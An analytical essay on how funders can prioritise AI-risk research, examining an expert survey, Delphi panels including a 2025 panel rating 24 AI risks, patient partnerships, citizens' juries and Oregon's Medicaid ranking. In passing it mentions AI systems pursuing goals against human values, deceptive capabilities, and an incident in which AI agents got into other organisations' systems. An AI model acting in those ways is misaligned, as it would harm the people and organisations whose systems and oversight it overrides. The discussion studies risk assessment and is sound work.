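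An average can also hide sharp disagreement. Building verifiable AI architectures, or systems designed so that people can prove things about their behaviour, ranked 45th but had the most divided ratings in the survey. The variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for agent oversight. Some of the 12 raters must have rated it very highly and others very low. A funder willing to back long shots might prefer such an area to one that everybody considers fairly good.

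### How the survey's definitions shaped its results

The threshold for severe harm works like the 15% ceiling in the CHNRI questions. A disaster that kills 101 people and one that kills everybody both count as severe, so the scale gives no extra credit for preventing extinction. People who worry mainly about extinction may have taken it into account anyway, but it's impossible to tell from the ranking how much they did.

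The threshold also affects whether research on present harms qualifies. A wrongful arrest or a racist hiring decision doesn't kill 100 people, so research on either would have to qualify through the harm's total economic impact. The definition doesn't specify whether the $10 billion must come from a single event or can add up from many small ones. Fraud losses of $20 billion a year, a figure the foundation invented, would qualify under the second interpretation but not under the first unless one fraud alone reached the threshold.

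The two-year limit applies only to research progress, not to when the harm occurs, so the survey could favour speculative harms despite its very short horizon. The limit does lower the ranking of slow research. Access control, which includes protecting the interfaces through which people reach a model's internal parameters, had the same importance rating as research on deception but ranked 41 places lower. With the same tractability rating, it would have tied for third place. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and recommend larger programmes lasting several years.

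The paper counts nine of the top 15 areas as work on evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. This work may rank highly because it is especially valuable, but it can also show measurable progress in two years. It is clear at the end of a grant whether a test for dangerous capabilities has been built, while a theory of why models become deceptive may take a decade.

The survey is least informative about the choice between present and speculative harms. O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance research and sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it. They included 20 technical areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, but none was ranked because none received three ratings for both importance and tractability. The organisers had invited roughly equal numbers of experts for each category, and later contacted 45 more people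 for categories with few responses.

It is unclear why so few people rated these areas. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine-learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in their own field. The wording may also have contributed, since fairness researchers could reasonably conclude that a survey about disasters with more than 100 deaths was not meant for them. Hardly anyone rated fairness research, so its absence from the top 15 does not show that experts thought poorly of it.

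The fraud team is in a similar position because the list contains no area for detecting AI-enabled fraud, and the closest area, methods for detecting and attributing text from language models, was among the 20 that dropped out. The foundation could use the survey to help choose between projects on AI agents, preferably after asking more people, but not to compare the control team with the fraud team.

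### Listing priorities without ranking them

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, also from 2025, avoids these statistical problems because it doesn't rank anything. It groups technical research under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. Researchers from rival companies and countries can endorse such a list more easily than a ranking, because it doesn't place anyone's work below anyone else's. Funders can also use it to find subjects they have overlooked.

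O'Brien and colleagues consider the lack of a ranking a gap, arguing that without one, funders may follow the most visible laboratories and the already dominant approaches. A ranking whose top entry rests on three ratings could also mislead funders, but they can see the number of ratings and give the ranking less weight. An unranked list gives them little reason to turn down any proposal that fits one of its headings. The British list of priorities for childhood cancer research had the same limitation.

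## Delphi panels

The Delphi method lets experts exchange arguments while hiding who made them. In a CHNRI exercise, experts never see each other's answers, so they can't correct each other's mistakes. Committee members can, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or talks most. In 2025, researchers used the Delphi method to question 272 experts about present and speculative AI harms in the same study. Researchers could not compare the two using the earlier IAPS survey because hardly anyone rated its fairness topics.

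### How the method works

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed Delphi in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the first question, which was how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. No experiment could settle this, so the Air Force had to rely on judgement. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

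*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the procedure. The experts answer questionnaires anonymously. They answer in several rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them a controlled summary of the group's responses. The final result is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer), so the experts don't have to agree on a text. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider.

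Suppose seven experts estimate what AI-enabled fraud will cost a small country next year, and answer $2, $5, $8, $10, $20, $40 and $100 million. The median is $10 million and the middle half runs from $5 million to $40 million. The organisers ask the experts at $2 million and $100 million for their reasons. If the expert at $100 million describes a large fraud that isn't in the published statistics, the others can raise their estimates in the next round. But that expert might be busy or unsure, and drop to $40 million without mentioning the fraud. The estimates would then be closer together, but the other experts wouldn't have learned about it.

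In many later panels, the organisers also set a *consensus rule*, which defines how much agreement counts as a consensus. On a five-point scale, for instance, they might require at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median.

### Tests against averages and meetings

Several rounds of questionnaires take months, so they are worthwhile only if they give more accurate estimates than asking everyone once and taking the median. The median is already a good estimate. Dalkey points out that it is at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, however the answers are distributed. For example, if the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further away.

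In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students, in 14 groups of 11 to 30, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's answer less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Dalkey blames the loss of accuracy in discussion partly on dominant speakers, since how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. He also blames pressure to conform and talk that has more to do with the members' own interests than with the question.

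Feedback improves a group's median mainly when people who know less change their answers more than people who know more. The experiments gave some sign of this. How much students changed their answers depended on their distance from the group's median and also on their distance from the true answer, which nobody had told them. The second effect would not appear if the students were merely following the majority.

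Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, later reviewed experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups, which average the judgments of people who don't interact. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. If Delphi had no advantage, chance would produce a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 only about 1% of the time, but a split as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that Delphi outperforms discussion groups is therefore weaker than the evidence that it outperforms statistical groups. Delphi also had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

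A count of wins doesn't show how much the extra rounds improved accuracy. Rowe and Wright also warn that findings are hard to generalise because the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often omit the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure produce the accuracy.

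Dalkey divided the material that decision makers use into knowledge, opinion and speculation, according to how much evidence supports it, and meant Delphi for opinion. He thought it hard to say whether "refined speculation" would help decision makers at all. He used "speculation" for material with little or no evidence behind it, whereas a speculative AI harm can have a good deal of indirect evidence. But the probability of an AI catastrophe is less like an almanac question than anything the students answered.

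### Agreement and accuracy

RAND, which developed the Delphi method, also published a harsh critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional method until someone had validated it experimentally. He found no systematic way of choosing the experts, and cited considerable evidence that laypeople often gave the same results. He thought that the panels produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and that people should be suspicious of forecasts that nobody checks against events.

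The charge of group suggestion is hard to test because persuasion and conformity produce similar results. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions usually converge, with a wide spread in the first round narrowing in each later one. This would happen if the best argument won, but also if people at the extremes got tired of defending themselves. Feedback can bring answers closer together without correcting an error that all the experts share.

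The spread of answers in a Delphi panel's first round is more informative than the spread in its last. In the 1968 experiments, the more the students' first answers differed, the larger the group's average error. A funder can therefore treat early disagreement as a warning. The procedure reduces disagreement in later rounds, so a narrow final range is much weaker evidence of accuracy, and anyone commissioning a panel has reason to ask for the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

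Dropout can create agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose six members of a panel favour a proposal and four oppose it. If three opponents leave, support rises from 60% to 86%. Sackman asked how organisers handle such losses, which is still worth asking of any panel.

His conclusions went beyond his evidence, as he partly admitted. He judged Delphi mainly against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, without systematically comparing its results with those of rival forecasting techniques. He said the unreliability of most Delphi results was suggested but not proven. Rowe and Wright's tally counts against his harshest verdict, at least for questions with known answers. The outside checks he demanded are harder to make when the answer isn't available, which is when people turn to Delphi. Khodyakov (2023) notes that organisations often use expert consensus in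 place of missing empirical evidence. This can guide urgent decisions, but the evidence is still missing.

### The 2025 panel on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a study in which a Delphi panel judged 24 AI risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The organisers work at MIT and the University of Queensland. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or analysis.

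The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. Dropout probably didn't change the results much. If the 58 who left would have estimated a probability 10 percentage points lower on average than those who stayed, including them would lower the overall average by about 2 points.

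Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Someone who thought a risk would probably do moderate damage but might be disastrous could give 70 points to "substantial", 10 to "catastrophic", and the rest to the other levels.

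They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Between rounds, the experts received charts of the group's answers, each other's anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries. Some took the exchange seriously. One raised a rating of governments' responsibility for biased systems "after further reflection". Another, who considered every part of the industry highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". A third disputed at some length an argument in one of the AI summaries that AI systems have no goals. These comments don't show how common such behaviour was, but they show more engagement than Sackman would have expected. His worry about manipulation applies mainly to the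 summaries, since a busy expert may read nothing else, even though the full comments were available.

The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Here, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in the supplement) were exactly on it. The panel considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments most of the responsibility.

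Consensus was most common at the ends of the scale. Experts reached it in 81% of cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of cases with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the consensus rule. When the median is the highest possible rating, at least half of the experts must have chosen it, so the rule's second condition is already nearly met.

Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to severity because they thought such rules don't suit answers given as probabilities. They report averages instead, and say that the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The figures that reached the newspapers therefore don't represent a consensus, even though the Delphi method is known for producing one.

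### What the experts expected

In the business-as-usual scenario, the average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Risk | People claiming expertise | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
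| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the table means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. False information is the clearest present harm of the five, and the panel rated its average severity almost as high as that of the most feared speculative harms. The panel gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, so its raters must have put more points on "severe" or fewer on the lowest levels to produce a similar average.

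Average severity is a poor guide for a funder because, like the AIH index, it treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the average by 0.1, and so does moving them from "negligible" to "minor". If the severe event would kill 10,000 people and the catastrophic one 2 million, the first change adds 199,000 expected deaths, while the second adds none.

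The categories also mix present and speculative harms. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or accidents. One expert included AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine here and estimated that they had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties so far. The category closest to the control team's concern is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its implied chance of catastrophe is about 17%, or 9% with mitigations.

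MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) rightly tells readers not to combine the probabilities of the different risks. Some of the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers is more a cause of other risks than a harm in itself. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks mostly described the same few disasters, it could be close to 10%.

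The 21.5% average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, the interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points among individual answers (4.75 ÷ 1.96 × √120). Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide probably means that many experts answered close to zero and a few answered above 50%. If so, a funder who uses the average as *q* is using an estimate that few of the experts held.

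Some press coverage confused the panel's average probability with the share of scientists who held a view. According to the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The average would be 20% if a fifth of the panel were certain and the rest saw no risk, but also if every member gave a 20% chance, and the headline fits only the first case. The article's summary also describes a catastrophe as something that "harms humanity or results in a million deaths", omitting the financial threshold that Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported.

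### What counts as a catastrophe

The financial threshold matters a great deal. Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale from the same sources as the AI Incident Tracker's scale, and both cover the same ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
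| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

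A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one column. Two risks with the same score may therefore involve very different disasters, such as a plague and a financial crash. Even within one column, the top level includes both 1.1 million deaths and human extinction. Assuming 40 remaining years per person, the first is a loss of 44 million DALYs and the second a loss of 320 billion.

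The scale also implies an exchange rate between money and lives, which is the smallest financial loss at each level divided by the smallest death toll. If "casualties" means deaths, the rate is $1 million per death at both the "substantial" level ($1 million for one death) and the "severe" level ($100 million for 100 deaths). At the "catastrophic" level it falls to $100,000, so a given financial loss equals ten times as many deaths as at the other two levels. Saeri and colleagues concede that the columns may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

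This vagueness is enough to reverse the foundation's choice between its two proposals. Under its invented figures, the control project is worth 0.05% of the expected harm from loss of control, and the fraud project is worth $200 million. Suppose the foundation uses the panel's 21.5% as the probability of catastrophe. The panel's answer is compatible with a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion or one that costs $100 billion. At $100 trillion, the control project is worth about $10.8 billion, or 54 times as much as the fraud project. At $100 billion, it is worth about $10.8 million, or about a nineteenth as much as the fraud project.

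The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud said this was too low compared with the other levels. Estimates of current damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, already exceeded $10 billion a year, and other research on global catastrophes used at least $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below it unchanged, so the scale now has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

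The change is defensible, since a category that some harms have already reached would do little to separate them from the rest. But its purpose was to exclude some existing damage from the definition of catastrophe. Under the old threshold, a few present harms might have counted as catastrophic with near certainty and ranked highest.

Harms that accumulate gradually may count as catastrophic, depending on how experts read the question. At least two published comments, one on discrimination and one on false information, use a threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, the foundation's estimate for fraud, $20 billion a year, would reach the catastrophic level by 2030 without any single disaster. Experts who pictured a single event would have given fraud a much lower score. An average over both groups combines answers to two different questions.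 The IAPS survey had the same problem with its $10 billion threshold.

Another expert asked whether the ratings should leave out harm that would have happened without AI, as a burden estimate should. The example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that makes some groups of patients' kidneys look healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. But these patients might do no better without the estimate, because the alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover.

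MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at this level intolerable. The comparison is fair for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but a 10% chance that scams cost $100 billion over five years is different, and the panel's figures don't separate the two. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference point for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it, which could change the count of 18.

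### Who rated which risks

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long questionnaire about its dangers. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database and from other participants' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Participants then chose which risks to rate, so the 120 people who rated dangerous capabilities were people who considered the subject part of their expertise.

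Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of selection may have raised the estimates. They reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, and that the panel's estimates are broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose check, since an order of magnitude below 21.5% is about 2%. Forecasters in tournaments have given even lower probabilities, though often for much larger disasters. The ranking of the foundation's two proposals reverses when *q* crosses 0.4%, and for many funders a factor of ten would determine the choice.

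According to the paper's statement on competing interests, anonymous, aggregated answers also limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity protects experts from domineering colleagues, but it doesn't stop a cybersecurity researcher from exaggerating the threat of cyberattacks, and may even make this easier by removing the risk of embarrassment. Dalkey's experiments better support letting people choose their subjects, because groups whose members rated themselves as competent on a question tended to answer it more accurately. But the participants were students answering questions with known answers, and their funding didn't depend on their responses.

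Part of the study avoids the problem because all 272 experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of consensus reality (21.6%). Three of these five were also in the top five for severity, so specialists exaggerating their own subjects can't explain the whole ranking. Agreement was modest, though, since even the top risk received only about twice the 12.5% that each would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

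The format of the severity question may have raised the lowest estimates as well. Even with mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. Raters dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each to be safe. If half of them put 10 points on "catastrophic" out of caution and the other half put none, the average is 5%. One expert, writing about toxic content, thought catastrophe unlikely but kept "a small tail risk" for it. A funder can learn little from such ratings about whether toxic content or any other low-ranked risk could cause a catastrophe.

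The panel finished its work in November 2025, months before the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems. If asked again now, some of the experts would presumably raise their estimates for misalignment, and others might be reassured by how little damage the agents did.

### Harms that the scale fits badly

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. The category covers people who trust AI systems too much, become emotionally dependent on them or lose the habit of judging for themselves. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may come to mind more easily when they choose their top concerns, or that they care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

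The second explanation fits the scale well, because none of the ten kinds of harm is psychological. An expert who thought that millions of people would become lonelier or worse at thinking had no obvious category for that harm, whereas the DALY would at least count those who became clinically depressed. A funder who used only the severity ranking would therefore put a widespread present harm near the bottom, partly because the scale omits psychological harm.

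The comments suggest that the experts were also answering different questions in the two parts of the survey. One expert chose overreliance because it develops silently and is very difficult to reverse, and deliberately left out likely harms, such as privacy breaches, that safeguards would probably soon reduce. This expert's list of concerns therefore includes a judgement about which problems will get solved, which the experts did not have to make when answering the severity question.

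The scale was an even worse fit for the treatment of AI systems themselves, because it describes only what happens to people, institutions and the environment. The 24 risks included "AI welfare and rights", the possibility that AI systems can suffer or deserve moral consideration, and 48 people claimed expertise in it. Experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems. Many found this difficult, and some were unsure whether the subject was harm to AI systems or harm to people who wrongly believe that such systems are conscious.

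Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main figures and put its ratings in the supplement. They warn against taking its low scores to mean that it doesn't matter, and add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals too. This was a reasonable way to handle bad data, but it doesn't settle how much priority AI welfare should get.

One expert's comment shows why a better-worded column wouldn't have been enough. The expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming ever has. On the five-point scale, a 99.999% chance of the bottom level and a 0.001% chance of the top one give an average of 1.00004, which is accurate but obscures everything the expert thought was important.

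### From risks to research

The panel's ranking of risks gives a research funder only part of the information it needs. In the foundation's formula, the panel's answers help estimate *H*, the size of the harm, but not whether a project would succeed or how much of the harm it would avert. Saeri and colleagues state that they didn't ask how tractable each risk was or which measures would work. The IAPS survey covered tractability, but with far fewer respondents.

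The difference between the two scenarios does not reliably show which risks respond best to effort. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. These risks may respond best to effort, but risks that start higher also have further to fall, and the experts may have had in mind measures that were already under way. Saeri and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations.

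The scenario is also a poor stand-in for a research grant. Its description was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined better software testing and another an international treaty. It has no budget, and it concerns practical measures by companies and governments, while the foundation would be paying somebody to invent new measures.

The risk that remains after mitigation doesn't show where research is needed either. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. A risk may persist because nobody has found a good remedy, which is a reason to look for one, or because the remedy isn't technical. In their comments on power centralisation, for instance, the experts blame the fact that the companies developing AI are also best placed to profit from it, which another laboratory study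 would not change.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, also attributes the organisers' own conclusions to the panel. It says that "experts point to three implications", namely stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The panel's ratings and some of its comments are consistent with all three, but the organisers didn't ask the panel to compare policies.

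Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable different mitigations are. The foundation could run a small one on its own two proposals. The questions would have to define each event precisely, for example an AI agent causing more than 10,000 deaths by 2035, and ask about deaths and financial losses separately. Each expert would estimate how far $10 million spent on a given kind of research would reduce the chance of that event or the harm it would cause. The organisers would then publish every answer from the first and last rounds, so that readers could see whether the panellists had agreed from the start, changed their minds for stated reasons, or merely moved towards the middle.

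## Deliberative panels of patients and citizens

A Delphi panel can estimate how many people a disaster would kill, but its members have no special authority to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death, whether harm to poor people should count for more, or how much people not yet born matter. Specialists who agree on which research is worthwhile can also rank it differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a successor to the unranked list of 2025, acknowledges that its contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise its objectives.

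One response is to divide the work. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that ordinary citizens are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it should bear, but not to diagnose a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. On this view, a panel could tell the foundation how to weigh privacy against deaths, but somebody else would have to estimate *q*, the probability of catastrophe.

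The CHNRI scoring method includes a step in which outside stakeholders set the weights of the criteria. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues describe how much these weights can vary. A global network of people interested in priority setting gave burden reduction a weight of 1.75 and each of the other four criteria about 0.9. Thirty South African stakeholders raised the weight of equity by 30% and lowered that of burden reduction by 9%. In the foundation's invented scores, fraud detection scores 14 points higher than the control project when all criteria have equal weight. With the projects' scores on each criterion unchanged, this lead grows to about 15 points under the South African weights and shrinks to about 3 under the global network's.

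Yoshida and colleagues found that 38 of the first 50 CHNRI exercises (76%) sought no input from wider stakeholders. Five used the global network's weights, and the other seven consulted groups of roughly 20 to 70 people, many of them researchers and officials. Only two exercises reported the effect of the weights. The top 20 ideas in one and the top 15 in the other were the same with and without them. But each exercise compared ideas within one field, where the projects probably differed less than fraud detection and preventing a catastrophe do.

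### A James Lind Alliance partnership, step by step

Patients have much more influence in the partnerships that produce the James Lind Alliance's top-ten lists, even if researchers have seldom changed their plans to follow those lists. The Alliance's *Guidebook* (2021) describes the procedure, which takes 12 to 18 months.

A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, chaired by an independent adviser, first agrees on the scope. It then runs an open survey asking all three groups what they want research to find out. An information specialist removes submissions that are out of scope and merges the rest into summary questions. The specialist also searches systematic reviews, which summarise all the reliable studies on a subject, and drops any question that research has already answered.

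The remaining list is usually too long to discuss, so a second survey shortens it. The partnership on type 2 diabetes had 114 questions, and more than 1,500 people each chose and ranked ten. Under the standard scoring, a first choice earns 10 points and a tenth choice earns 1. Organisers use the points to rank the questions twice, once for patients and carers and once for clinicians, and then combine the two rankings. If 1,200 clinicians and 300 patients reply, adding all their points together would give the clinicians 80% of the influence, but combining the rankings gives each group half.

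In the diabetes partnership, patients and clinicians disagreed so much that the steering group gave up on a combined ranking. It shortlisted the 23 questions that had reached one group's top ten and added one more from the top ten of black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

The last step is a workshop of 12 to 30 people, who usually discuss about 25 questions. Everyone ranks the questions at home beforehand. Three small groups, each with a mix of patients, carers and clinicians, then discuss and rank them, and the facilitators add up the ranks. Everyone looks at the result together, then people move to new groups and rank the questions again. The whole room settles the top ten in a final session.

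The Alliance doesn't let drug companies or researchers who don't treat patients vote, because it thinks they have enough influence over research already. By contrast, only researchers took part in the IAPS survey of AI research priorities. In an AI version of a partnership, fraud victims and the bank staff who help them would vote, while the fraud team and the AI companies would watch. That could work well for choosing among questions about fraud, but not for loss of control, because voters must have personal or professional experience of the problem and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Each partnership also covers only one condition or area of care, so the procedure doesn't compare different problems, such as diabetes and depression, with each other.

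The Alliance concedes that different people on a different day could produce a different list. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, also conclude from interviews that "process uncertainties" may influence the priorities. Holding two workshops on the same shortlist, with different participants and facilitators, would be a good test of this. Two top-ten lists drawn at random from 25 questions would share four questions on average, so sharing eight would be reassuring but sharing only five would be worrying.

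### Citizens' juries and fair procedure

A *citizens' jury* consists of people with no particular connection to the problem. The American political scientist Ned Crosby developed the idea in the early 1970s. Typically, 12 to 24 members of the public spend several days hearing and questioning expert witnesses, discuss the evidence among themselves, and deliver a verdict with reasons. Larger versions are usually called citizens' assemblies. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual recruitment method, in which organisers invite a random sample of the population and choose members by lottery from those who accept.

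The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin took another approach in 1997. They thought that reasonable people would never agree on principles precise enough to ration health care, so they asked what would make a decision legitimate to those who lose by it. Their standard, *accountability for reasonableness*, has four conditions:

- *Publicity*: the decision maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
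- *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting everyone's needs within a limited budget.
- *Revision and appeals*: people can challenge a decision, and the decision maker can change it in the light of new evidence.
- *Enforcement*: someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

A foundation can meet these conditions without holding a jury. If it chose the control team, it would publish its estimate of *q* and its other assumptions so that the fraud team could contest them. Choosing a project because the founder finds it more interesting would fail the relevance condition. But the standard doesn't rank projects, so two foundations could both satisfy it and fund opposite ones. It is most useful as a check on a ranking made by other means.

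### Oregon's ranked list

The US state of Oregon tried to combine a formula with public values on a large scale. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, starts the story with Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant in 1987. The legislature had just stopped paying for transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and he died. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, proposed that Medicaid cover everyone below the poverty line but pay only for the more important treatments. A commission would rank all treatments, and the legislature would fund them from the top of the list down, as far as its budget allowed.

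The commission had 11 members, including five doctors and four consumer representatives. It began with a formula:

priority = cost / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Treatments with lower results ranked higher. Researchers telephoned residents in early 1990 to measure quality of life. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* reports that 1,001 people rated six limitations and 23 symptoms from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The survey drew on a scale that starts at 1 and subtracts a penalty for each problem. With the scale's original Californian weights, a person who has a bad cough, spends most of the day in bed and can manage only self-care scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605.

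The first list, in 1990, ranked some tooth caps above surgery for appendicitis. The physician David Hadorn published the figures behind this in 1991:

| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost | Cost per year of full quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $119 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

An appendectomy does about 145 times as much good as a tooth cap but costs about 151 times as much, so it ranked slightly lower. The arithmetic is right, since the state could cap 151 teeth for the price of one appendectomy and gain slightly more in total. The public objected to a formula in which small benefits to many people could outweigh one person's life.

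The ethicist Albert Jonsen had already named this reaction the *rule of rescue* in 1986, meaning the felt duty to save people who face imminent death, whatever the cost. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his description, and *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts that Hadorn used the idea to explain the outrage in Oregon.

Bad data were also to blame. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list, about what a random order would give, and 0.39 for the 1991 list, made after the commission had dropped the formula. The commissioners' judgement therefore matched the published estimates more closely than their cost-effectiveness formula had.

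To make the second list, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories first. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery ranked highest, followed by maternity care, then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that barely improve quality of life ranked last. The Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* attributes the order of the categories to public input and the commissioners' judgement. The public input included 11 public hearings, 47 town meetings and the telephone survey, according to *Priority setting in health care*. The commissioners ranked treatments within each category using data on outcomes, then moved those whose positions seemed unreasonable. The survey scores had little influence on the order.

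The 1991 list had 709 treatments, and the legislature chose to cover the first 587. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying it undervalued the lives of disabled people. Any scale like Oregon's carries this risk. If healthy respondents give life in a wheelchair a low score, a treatment that saves someone's life but leaves them in a wheelchair gains fewer points than one that restores them completely. Still, Bodenheimer calls the government's reason somewhat questionable, and some Oregonians suspected election-year politics.

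The commission then re-ranked everything by the chances of death and disability with and without treatment, and 85% of the items stayed in almost the same place. Both methods may have detected the same real differences between treatments, or the commissioners may have known by then what a sensible list looked like and steered both methods towards it.

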